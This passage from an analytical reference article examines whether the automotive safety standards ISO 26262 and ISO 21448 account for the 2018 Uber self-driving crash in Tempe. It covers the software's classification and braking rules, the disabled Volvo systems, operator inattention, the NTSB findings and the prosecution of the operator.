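**Classification** is the hardest of these to judge. The software had a category for pedestrians but never assigned Herzberg to it. The labels it gave her instead were errors in ISO 26262's sense, even though nobody found a fault that caused them.

On the narrow reading, the misclassifications were a malfunction only if they broke a requirement. No sensible specification would require a classifier to be right every time, because no classifier is. Under a hypothetical requirement to recognise 99% of pedestrians at 50 metres, a system that missed one pedestrian in a hundred would still comply, even if the car hit that person. The software would probably have broken any requirement for stable labels, though, because it switched Herzberg's label several times in little more than a second.

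The software followed its designers' rule that an object with a new label counted as a new object, so it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. The rule has some logic, since a changed label may mean that the software was wrong about what it had been following, but the NTSB does not give Uber's reasons. On the wide reading, the rule defeated the system's purpose because it removed the evidence that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane.

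The missing goal was a gap in the requirements, and on the narrow reading a system cannot violate an unwritten requirement. Putze and colleagues point out that omissions, such as failing to adjust speed or distance, make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. This supports the wide reading but not the narrow one, because the car omitted only actions it was not required to take. The gap was not simply an oversight, since Uber had trained its operators to cover it.

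Action suppression is the clearest case for the narrow reading. Engineers wrote the rule, named it and had a reason for it, and according to the logs, the car followed it for exactly one second.

The Tempe crash is also the most awkward case for the wide reading, because the one-second delay served one safety purpose, avoiding needless emergency braking, but worked against another. The decision not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe is harder to excuse, because by then the system had finished its one-second check and the danger was still there. Anyone who reads design intent as purpose has to decide which purposes count and how to rank them, without guidance from the definition.

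Uber and Volvo had arranged for the Volvo systems to be off, and a system switched off as planned is not malfunctioning. The answer changes if the item is the whole car, because the car had equipment that might have prevented the crash but was switched off.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by the interaction of electronic systems as well as by each system separately. If Uber had left Volvo's systems running alongside its own, any dangerous behaviour caused by a conflict between them would have been a malfunction on nearly any reading of the standard. Uber removed that danger by switching off Volvo's systems, but created another that the standard, read narrowly, does not cover.

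### The case for the standard

An engineer who works with ISO 26262 might object that the narrow reading misrepresents the standard, because bad requirements are also faults, specifically systematic ones. Uber's one-second delay looks like a systematic fault. All the company's XC90s ran the same system, so any of them would have done the same in the same circumstances, and replacing a part would not have helped.

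At least some practitioners teach that incorrect requirements are systematic faults. *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a blog post by the engineering services firm eInfochips, gives the example of a customer's specification with incorrect requirements, which reviewers catch and correct. A blog post is weak evidence, but ISO itself lists requirements specification among the activities that influence functional safety. On this view, Uber's rules were faults, the absence of braking was a failure, and a competent review under ISO 26262 should have found the problem before the car was put on the road.

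The other defence is that the committee defined "hazard" only for its own standard. The note attached to the definition, reproduced in a glossary titled *ISO 26262 용어*, restricts it "to the scope of the ISO 26262 series of standards". The scope clause adds that other safety standards can complement this one. A crash caused by bald tyres does not refute a standard for brakes. Likewise, it would be unfair to say that ISO 26262 declared the Tempe car safe, since it covers only one source of danger and leaves the others to other documents.

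A defender of ISO 26262 could reasonably argue either that a bad requirement is a systematic fault, so the standard covers the Tempe crash, or that the crash falls outside the standard's limited scope. These defences are incompatible, because the second implies that Uber's rules were not faults in the relevant sense.

The scope defence is the better reading of the text of the two. Its weakness is that the document meant to cover what ISO 26262 leaves out had not been published when the crash happened in March 2018. Schildbach described it as still forthcoming the next month, and the first version appeared in 2019.

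### Why the systematic-fault defence fails

A requirement can be incorrect only by comparison with something else, which in the eInfochips example is presumably what the customer needed. Since ISO 26262 defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour, Uber's rule was a fault only if the intended behaviour differed from what the rule prescribed. The defence depends on the wide reading, so it cannot be used to support that reading.

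The defence is strongest when it compares the car's behaviour with a more general requirement. If Uber's item definition had said "brake for pedestrians in the car's path", then a timer that prevented the car from braking was a mistake by the company's own standard. But this argument applies only to inconsistent specifications. A company whose documents consistently leave emergencies to the operator has made no such mistake, even though its cars will behave in the same way.

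If every unsafe design were instead treated as a fault, the word would still separate avoidable harm from unavoidable harm, such as hitting someone who steps out too late for any brakes to help. But it would no longer separate a system that departs from its design from one whose design is dangerous. Engineers need that distinction because the remedies differ. A second computer protects against a burnt-out processor but not against a bad rule, since two computers running Uber's software would both have withheld the brakes.

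Testing has the same limitation. An engineer who checked Uber's software against its specification would have passed the version that waited one second and reported a bug in a version that braked at once.

The companion document is the strongest evidence that the standards committees did not intend the wide reading. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) does not apply to "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series". On the wide reading, a dangerous specification would already be such a fault, so the exclusion would remove much of the document's own subject matter.

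Koopman and Widen also argue that companies that care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation makes compliance cheapest. The two would therefore rather change the wording than rely on teaching people to read the old wording generously.

The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 starts from a list of malfunctions. On the narrow reading, action suppression is not on the list, so a company could avoid the work of rating its dangers, setting a safety goal for it and writing requirements to meet that goal. On the wide reading, the company would have to do this work, and the rating could be severe.

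Schildbach explains the rating as a sum of three grades. Engineers grade severity of harm from 0 to 3, exposure from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 (controllable in general) to 3 (difficult or impossible to control). A total of 10 puts the danger in level D, the strictest of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. A lower total, or a zero for any of the three, means ordinary quality management is enough.

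Take a car that drives on towards a pedestrian at 45 mph. The harm may well be fatal, so severity is 3. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing mid-block, so 4 is a plausible grade for exposure. If nobody is at the wheel, controllability is 3, and

$$3 + 4 + 3 = 10$$

which is level D. With an attentive operator, engineers might grade controllability at 1, which makes the total 8 and the level B. If they graded it 0, on the grounds that an operator can simply brake, the standard would require no special measures at all.

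These grades are only an illustration, and the NTSB does not describe Uber carrying out any such analysis. But the grades show that the wide reading would not have guaranteed a safer car. The controllability grade is based on an average driver in suitable condition. The operator, who was looking down for 5 of the last 6 seconds, did not fit that description, and an analysis that relied on her could have removed all the requirements.

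Koopman and Widen give no example of a company that chose the cheaper reading, and there is no sign that Uber wrote its rules with ISO 26262 in mind. Their prediction is still plausible, because here the cheaper reading also fits the standard's text better. Under that reading, the Tempe crash involved no malfunction, except possibly the unstable classification.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Whatever the right label, Uber's engineers had to decide what to fix. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. None of the technical changes that the NTSB lists was the repair of a broken part or a coding error. Uber mainly rewrote rules:

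- The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and used them to predict its path.
- It could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency. Uber first shortened the one-second delay, while testing the effect, and then removed it.
- It braked hard even if that would only make a crash less severe.
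- The limit on how fast braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the cap on braking itself stayed at 7 m/s², the system could reach it in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) while the ADS was driving. It moved its own radars to a different frequency to stop the interference, and the two companies worked out which system should have priority in different circumstances if both triggered emergency braking.

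These changes reverse four of the five elements in the table. For the fifth, classification, the NTSB reports only that Uber changed how the system combined sensor data. This is roughly what one would expect if four of the problems were decisions and the fifth was at least partly a limit on what the software could recognise.

A change after a crash doesn't prove that the old design was wrong, since a company under scrutiny may change anything that looks bad. Removing action suppression is more informative than most such changes, because Uber had introduced it for fear of false alarms and could now check whether the fear was justified. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent dangers. However, its cars were driving at a maximum of 25 mph, and a slower car needs less braking for the same obstacle, so fewer situations turn into emergencies. The result may not hold at 45 mph,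 the speed limit in Tempe.

More direct evidence comes from a simulation that Uber ran at the investigators' prompting. It recreated the crash using Herzberg's known positions and tested a September 2018 version of Uber's software. According to the company, the new software correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and avoided the crash.

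Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had had six months to study. Software can do well on a known case without being much better at new ones. The simulation also tested the new software as a whole, so it does not show which change made the difference.

A rough calculation helps to separate them. It is this reference's own, and again ignores the delay in the brakes. Suppose first that Uber had changed only the braking rules. At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system recognised the emergency, the car was 22.2 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. With the faster build-up it would have reached full permitted braking after 0.35 seconds, with 15.6 metres left and a speed of 18.1 metres per second. It would have hit her at

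$$\sqrt{18.1^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 15.6} \approx 10.4 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 23 mph. That is much better than 39 mph, with about a third of the energy, but still a collision with a pedestrian.

Now suppose instead that Uber had left the braking rules alone and the software had merely predicted her path correctly 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was then 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. To stop in time it needed a deceleration of

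$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 74} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or slightly more, to allow for the gradual build-up. This is well under half of what the old rules permitted. It would not have counted as an emergency, and action suppression would never have begun.

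## Does the standard for safety without malfunctions capture the Tempe crash?

On a narrow reading of ISO 26262, the Tempe crash falls under its companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no faults but is poorly specified or limited in its abilities. This standard covers the software's part in the crash well, but it is less suited to the decisions of the people who designed, supervised and staffed the test.

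### Work on the standard began before the crash

Work on the standard began before the Tempe crash, though the crash may have influenced later drafts. Putze and colleagues date the start of the work to 2016, two years before Herzberg died, and ISO published the first version in January 2019, ten months after the crash. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, an undated trade article and a weaker source, adds that the text was originally going to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, and that its scope and complexity delayed the new edition of that standard.

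The 2019 version was a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary document that ISO aimed mainly at emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver-assistance systems. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but "additional measures might be necessary". Even if it had existed in March 2018, it would have given only partial guidance on a system that Uber intended for Level 4.

National standards bodies voted on ISO's draft of the full standard between January and April 2021, and ISO published the final text in June 2022. According to the foreword, this edition extends the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworks the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and adds a chapter on monitoring vehicles once customers are using them (ISO, 2022). By June 2026, ISO had marked it "to be revised".

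The 2022 standard applies only to systems in series-production vehicles, so, like ISO 26262, it would not strictly cover a test car. But it is again useful to ask whether its categories describe what happened.

### From an insufficiency to harm

ISO 21448 takes most of its vocabulary from ISO 26262 but changes the definition of a hazard. A hazard is still a potential source of harm, but its cause is now "the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", which need not be a malfunction. A car can therefore present a hazard while behaving exactly as specified.

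The causal chain starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness already in the vehicle when it leaves the factory. ISO distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, the specification of an adaptive cruise control may include too little detail about following distance, so the car drives too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor.

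The weakness has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. Poor recognition is the insufficiency, whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. The braking leads to harm only if the situation allows it, for instance because another car is following closely, and nobody regains control in time.

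The hypothetical brake controller that waits until 0.8 seconds before a collision to brake is hard to classify under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, its late braking is an insufficiency of specification, regardless of what its designers intended.

ISO also addresses the argument that a bad requirement is a systematic fault. It concedes that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults", but says that they call for different measures. It then states that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", which clearly supports the narrow reading. However, this statement dates from four years after the crash and comes from the newer standard, which needed a scope distinct from that of ISO 26262.

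### The software and the missing safeguard

In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person wheeling a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Darkness may have been part of that condition, although the lidar, which supplied most of the labels, provides its own light. The hazardous behaviour was the car driving on towards her. The table covers the five elements already judged under ISO 26262 and adds the vehicle operator.

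| Element | Category in ISO 21448 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Performance insufficiency | Well, unless a hidden coding error caused it |
| Discarded tracking history | Insufficiency of specification | Well, in combination with the unstable labels |
| No goal of crossing mid-block | Insufficiency of specification | Very well |
| Action suppression, with no braking to soften a crash | Insufficiency of specification | The definition covers it, although Uber had a safety reason for the delay |
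| Disabled Volvo systems | Insufficiency of specification of the whole car | Loosely, because the chain has no term for a missing safeguard |
| Inattentive operator | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Well for her inattention, poorly for the staffing decisions behind it |

Unstable classification is easier to judge under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262, because the only question is whether a technical limitation contributed to the danger. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 lists incorrect classification and incorrect tracking among the limitations that designers should expect.

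The changing labels caused much of their harm because the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time the label changed. That rule would have done no harm if the labels had been stable. ISO 21448 calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, a weakness in one element that becomes dangerous only together with weaknesses in others. This combination does not explain the wrong forecast during the one-second period when the label remained "bicycle".

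The missing goal closely resembles one of the standard's examples, in which a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The standard also covers action suppression. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give "an inadequate braking level in a given scenario" as an example of a vehicle-level insufficiency of specification, and for a full second Uber's system did not brake for Herzberg at all.

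The closest parallel to Volvo's disabled systems is a countermeasure in the 2019 version of the standard. In that example, an object detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but rejects the detection because pedestrians do not move that fast. A separate braking system, with its own sensing and processing, prevents the collision. Uber's car had such a system from the factory, but the car switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on. This could be classed as an insufficient specification of the whole car, but the standard's causal chain traces how a weakness becomes dangerous behaviour and does not separately account for a safeguard that someone disabled.

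### The operator's inattention as misuse

ISO 21448 defines misuse as use "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver turns on a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour but makes the result harder to control or more severe. The standard's example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free assistance system is steering.

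Vasquez's long glances away from the road were indirect misuse, because they kept her from correcting the software's misprediction of Herzberg's path in time but did not cause it. The standard requires developers to look for reasonably foreseeable misuse and find ways to prevent it, or to detect it and limit its effects, even though the word "misuse" may seem to blame the user. A car that cannot do either has a second functional insufficiency, separate from the one that makes it drive dangerously.

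ISO illustrates this with a car that has a camera to check whether its driver is paying attention. Harm requires three things to happen together: the driver stops watching, some condition prevents the camera from detecting this, and another condition makes the car take a wrong path. In Tempe, the operator's inattention could go undetected without any special condition, because Uber's inward-facing camera recorded her but nobody monitored her attention in real time. The NTSB found that the company could have checked the recordings afterwards but rarely did. Her inattention was also foreseeable, since Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

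A company might still try to exclude the crash as "feature abuse", which the standard does not cover and defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Watching television at the wheel, if that is what Vasquez was doing, was deliberate and against the rules. But experts interviewed for *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US regulator NHTSA, counted as abuse acts such as ignoring a request to take over or fixing a weight to the steering wheel to defeat a sensor. Vasquez had no monitor to defeat, and the only alert that concerned Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact. Misuse is therefore the better label, but the boundary is vague, and a developer who classifies phone use as abuse can leave it out of the analysis.

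### A known scenario

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. They use analysis, simulation and road tests to discover unknown hazardous scenarios, which then count as known. They improve the system, or restrict where and when it may drive, until it can handle those scenarios safely. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone could ever empty Area 3.

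Automotive IQ describes the standard as concentrating on "unknown and unsafe" operations, but the Tempe scenario was known. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators were trained to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks and routinely encountered them. The software had a separate rule for pedestrians not near a crosswalk, so its designers had evidently thought about them. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along roughly 500 feet of the road around the crash site. The count does not show how many of them crossed the road, and the NTSB thinks an ordinary day would bring fewer people, because a nearby business held a musical event during the count.

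How much Uber knew also depends on how specifically one describes the scenario. Uber certainly knew that pedestrians cross mid-block, but it may never have considered a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across while the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Still, a person wheeling a bicycle is an obvious variation on a person walking, and according to Becker and colleagues, developers who find a new type of scenario on the road can explore such variations in simulation. The engineers also knew about the rule that discarded the tracking history, because it was their own.

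Familiarity with a route says rather little about safety on it. An annex to ISO 21448, as Putze and colleagues report it, gives a formula for the amount of testing needed to show that some hazardous behaviour is rarer than a rate *R*. If the behaviour never occurs during the test, the amount needed at a confidence level α is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R}$$

Suppose that Uber had driven all 50,000 laps in autonomous mode without hitting a pedestrian, which is at least consistent with the incidents that the NTSB lists. Solving for *R* at 95% confidence gives

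$$R = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{50{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{16{,}700}$$

The laps would show only that the car hit a pedestrian less than once in 16,700 laps, or about 187,000 miles. That rate would apply to the car and its operator together, because operators were there to intervene. It also assumes that the software stayed the same throughout, which is unlikely for a system in development.

### A braking rule chosen on purpose

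The standard's definition of "insufficiency" covers action suppression, even though the word suggests an oversight and Uber's engineers chose suppression deliberately, for fear of false alarms. A specification is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, and ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any given time.

However, ISO 21448 also gives developers reasons to adopt rules of this kind. In the 2019 version, the AEB examples mostly concern cars that brake unnecessarily, and an annex deals with acceptable rates of false alarms. One example recommends limiting how hard the system may brake, so that a rear-end collision does less damage, and treats that limit as part of the intended behaviour. The document also lists handing control to the driver as a way to reduce risk. If the document had existed before the crash, an Uber engineer could have read it as support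 for limiting braking force, waiting a second and leaving emergencies to the operator.

The same document lets developers accept more of one risk in return for less of another. One of its suggested principles is the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good", under which a new system should not be significantly riskier overall than comparable existing ones. A company could argue that fewer rear-end collisions made up for a slower response to real emergencies.

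Two other provisions count against Uber's rule, and they seem stronger. The first requires a handover to be controllable and to create no additional risk for the driver. Uber's system gave no alert when the one-second period began, so the operator could not know that a handover was under way. The 2022 standard, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A low average risk is therefore not enough if one group faces an unreasonable risk. People who cross away from crosswalks are such a group, and Uber's software assigned them no goal.

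The developer judges, at least initially, whether the risk to them was unreasonable. Under the 2019 version, a company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has met them. Putze and colleagues find that the 2022 text also has few firm requirements. Its chapters on evaluating hazards, analysing triggering conditions and planning tests do not require a developer to quantify any risk.

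### The human as the main safeguard

ISO 21448 leaves more room for over-reliance on the operator than its chapter on misuse suggests. Early in the process, developers ask whether a hazardous event could cause harm and whether people could control it. Unlike ISO 26262, the standard treats both as yes-or-no questions at this stage and ignores how often the situation comes up. If the event is "controllable in general", developers document their evidence and need not set a limit for the remaining risk. Putze and colleagues call the yes-or-no approach a regression from the grading in ISO 26262 and object that the standard gives no reason for it.

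An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Uber could therefore have rated the event controllable, which would have reclassified a known hazardous scenario as a known harmless one without any change to the software. Under the 2019 version, developers "can" consider late or absent reactions at this point, but they are not required to.

Later in the process, the annex offers a way to put the operator into numbers. It estimates the rate of harm as a product:

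$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}$$

Here *R*<sub>HB</sub> is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, that nobody controls the resulting event, and that harm of the given severity follows.

Suppose a company assumes that its operators will fail to control one event in a hundred, which makes the third factor 0.01. Vasquez spent 34% of her driving time looking down. If she failed to control every event that occurred during those glances, the third factor would be at least 0.34, and the company would have underestimated the rate of harm by a factor of at least 34. This overstates the error, since some glances end in time for the operator to react, but even a third of that factor would be a serious underestimate.

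Putze and colleagues criticise the annex for assuming that developers know these probabilities from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. The probability that an operator is inattentive, for example, does depend on it. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. If Uber's software had driven more reliably, hazardous behaviour would have been rarer, but operators would also have had less reason to watch for it. Multiplying the old probability of inattention by the new, lower rate of hazardous behaviour would overstate the improvement.

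Staffing decisions fit the standard even less well. Functional insufficiencies are shortcomings of the vehicle's functions or electronic parts. Uber's decision to send out one operator instead of two was neither, although the NTSB found that it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection. The 2022 standard covers remote operators and back offices where they can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it might have covered a colleague watching from a control room, but it has no obvious place for one in the next seat. A careful developer could record "two attentive operators" as an assumption about how people will use the car, and would then have to repeat the analysis when removing one. Otherwise, the causal chain would include only the result of the staffing decision, a lone operator who stopped watching, and the standard would classify that as misuse.

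### Where the two standards meet

Becker and colleagues tested how far one analysis could serve both standards. They applied it to lane centring and lane changing in a generic Level 3 system for motorways, which drives itself but can ask a person to take over. They drew up a single list of hazards and safety goals, then assigned causes that involved an electronic failure to ISO 26262, and technical limits and foreseeable misuse without a failure to ISO 21448. Under ISO 21448, they found 59 possible triggering events from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, 22 from misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. They ran no simulations or road tests, so the study shows that the method produces plausible lists, but not that they are complete.

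They noted that a SOTIF analysis, unlike an item definition under ISO 26262, needs a preliminary description of the sensors and algorithms. Engineers required to describe Uber's tracking algorithm before the Tempe crash would at least have had in front of them the rule that discarded the tracking history.

Hazards can be sorted between the two standards only if one can recognise a failure. Nearly everything in the Tempe crash falls under ISO 21448, because investigators found nothing broken. The exception is the unstable classification, whose cause the NTSB never established. It belongs under ISO 26262 if a coding error caused it and under ISO 21448 if the classifier's limits did, though the car would have behaved identically either way. ISO acknowledges that the two kinds of cause can have the same effects at vehicle level.

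Czarnecki and Kuwajima see a different gap, which is that the standard's causal chain treats an error as a single step. In perception software, which often relies on artificial intelligence, the danger usually lies in a sequence of errors. If a detector misses an obstacle in one frame, the car can make up for it by braking a little harder afterwards, but if the detector keeps missing the obstacle, it becomes too late for braking to help. They therefore propose that developers specify hazardous patterns of error, such as losing an obstacle for more than a set total time while approaching it, and trace how a pattern in perception causes one in prediction and then in planning.

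This describes Tempe better than the standard's own model does. No single wrong label made the crash unavoidable. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and within Uber's braking limits the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software could therefore make errors for about 3.4 seconds without causing a collision. If the car had been able to use its full braking power instantly, that margin would have been about a second longer. How much perceptual error was tolerable thus depended on the braking rules, and an analysis of each element by itself could easily miss this dependence.

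A more basic problem is that ISO 21448 defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines that term. Putze and colleagues show that inferring its meaning from the rest of the standard is circular. The standard describes hazardous behaviour as behaviour that stems from a functional insufficiency and may lead to a hazard, but it defines both functional insufficiencies and hazards in terms of hazardous behaviour. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, noticed the same omission and defined the term themselves as a concrete action of the vehicle, visible from outside as movement, that brings about at least one hazard. One of their examples is a driverless car that does not brake to a stop for a pedestrian in its lane.

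On that definition, the hazardous behaviour in Tempe was the car's movement towards Herzberg, and the one-second timer was a cause inside the system. Graubohm and colleagues insist on distinguishing the behaviour from its cause, contrary to an example in the standard that uses the same term for both.

Engineers need a definition of hazardous behaviour because they assess a design before any crash has shown which behaviour is dangerous. Under the present wording, Uber could have argued that driving on for a second was not hazardous, because the operator was there to brake. Putze and colleagues would return to the general definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, and count any behaviour that can lead to a hazard as hazardous. Driving on towards a pedestrian would then be hazardous regardless of who was responsible for braking. Engineers would consider the operator only in the next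 step, when they judge whether anyone could still prevent the harm.

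## How did investigators and prosecutors classify the Tempe crash?

The NTSB, which was investigating the causes of the Tempe crash, and prosecutors, who were looking for crimes, both gave the most weight to the role of the vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Neither visibly used ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 to reach their conclusions. Accident researchers who have since reviewed much of the same evidence give more weight to Uber and its regulators.

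### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system (ADS), because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of an adequate way to deal with automation complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

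An NTSB probable cause explains a single event afterwards, without assigning blame. The agency's investigations have "no adverse parties", and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A probable cause also serves a different purpose from a definition of hazard, which engineers use before any crash to decide which behaviour needs a safeguard. The NTSB could therefore name the operator in its probable cause without having settled whether the software was safe.

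The NTSB addressed the software in its 19 findings. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the system's "functional limitations", including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. It also found that Uber made testing on public roads riskier both by designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them.

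"Functional limitations" is close in wording and meaning to the "functional insufficiencies" of ISO 21448. The NTSB largely accepted such limitations as normal in a system under development, but criticized Uber for having too few layers of protection for when the software got something wrong.

None of these design features, including the one-second delay in braking, appears in the statement of probable cause. The statement cites the operator's distraction, and its closest reference to the design is the phrase about inadequate risk assessment, which describes how Uber worked rather than what its car did.

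### Three uses of "failure"

In ISO 26262, a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. The NTSB comes close to this sense when it notes that the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Elsewhere it uses the word more loosely, describing ADS development as a process "expected to contain errors and failures" and referring to the system's "expectations of failure". Its examples of expected errors include false alarms and failing to detect an object, which can happen while every component meets its specification. The system could therefore have had several failures that night in the looser sense without having any in the ISO 26262 sense.

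The probable cause uses "failure" in a third sense, in which a person does not do an assigned task. This is the closest thing in the Tempe crash to a malfunction. Uber's procedures required an attentive operator and Vasquez did not follow them, whereas the software, as far as anyone can tell, followed its rules. An investigator who looks for departures from the plan will notice her inattention before questioning the plan. There is no sign that the NTSB reasoned this way, but a narrow reading of ISO 26262 would suggest the same probable cause if that standard covered people.

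The NTSB looked at industry standards. It named SAE International's March 2015 guidelines for testing prototype ADSs on public roads, which cover operator training, operator oversight and route selection, and UL 4600, a draft standard for evaluating the safety of Level 4 and 5 production vehicles. The NTSB mentions neither ISO standard in its discussion of industry efforts, and ISO is not in the report's list of abbreviations. The most likely reason is that neither standard is meant for test vehicles.

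### A job that people do badly

The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. It summarizes the research on monitoring automation by saying that humans "are very poor at this task".

Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since finishing her training. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at the company had watched a video of her at work before the crash, which could have shown whether so many uneventful laps had made her careless.

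Uber said it cut the crew from two to one so that it could run more test cars. It also said that a new tablet had made recording the system's behaviour simpler. The NTSB agreed about the tablet, but noted that the person watching the road now had to look away to use it. A second operator could also have spotted a danger, and their presence would have reminded the driver what the job was.

Uber had no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The company's policy required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez, the operator, took neither. The missing tests are evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules, but the NTSB ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash.

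### Was the operator the right choice?

The best argument for the NTSB's choice is that an attentive operator would have had time. The agency put the available time at 2 to 4 seconds, apparently by subtracting the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. That is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. This reference's own estimate starts from distances instead, and ignores the delay in the brakes. From 20 metres per second, at the 9 m/s² that the car could manage, stopping takes

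$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

When the car came out of the bend it was 74 metres from the point of impact. An operator who saw Herzberg then could have waited

$$\frac{74 - 22}{20} \approx 2.6 \text{ seconds}$$

before braking. Counted from the radar's first detection, at about 107 metres, the figure is 4.2 seconds.

The operator did not need to stop the car to avoid hitting Herzberg. Police calculated that she would have been clear of it if she had walked another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres), according to press reporting cited in Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). At her pace, that would have taken about 0.4 seconds.

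The NTSB called Vasquez's long glance on the previous lap a clear example of deliberate distraction. She had also put the phone in the console before setting out, a decision that research on complacency can only partly explain.

Still, many things had to go wrong for the crash to happen, and both Vasquez's inattention and the software's wrong forecasts seem to have been necessary. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path when the car left the bend, ordinary braking would have been enough, and Vasquez's inattention would have harmed nobody that night. Choosing one as *the* cause therefore requires a further reason. One possible reason is that Vasquez broke a rule. Another consideration is who could most easily have prevented the crash, which points more towards Uber, because it could change the design and staffing for every car at once and had already caught operators using their phones.

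The NTSB's own recommendations point the same way. All six of them, as the NTSB lists them, are addressed to organisations:

- NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, should require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads, and should evaluate these reports, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. This makes two recommendations.
- Arizona should require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and should have experts review each application. This makes two more.
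- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same requirements.
- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system.

The self-assessments were voluntary at the time. Only 16 companies had submitted one to NHTSA, although 62 held permits to test in California. The recommendations would change how companies and governments supervise testing, and they follow from the contributing factors much more than from the probable cause.

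### The prosecutions

In criminal law, unlike in NTSB reports, "probable cause" means enough evidence to charge someone. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The NTSB did not adopt its final report, which described the braking rules, until that November.

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through criminal negligence. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty instead to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment does not require a death, so her conviction does not settle whether her inattention legally caused Herzberg's. Because there was no trial, no trial jury weighed her conduct against Uber's design.

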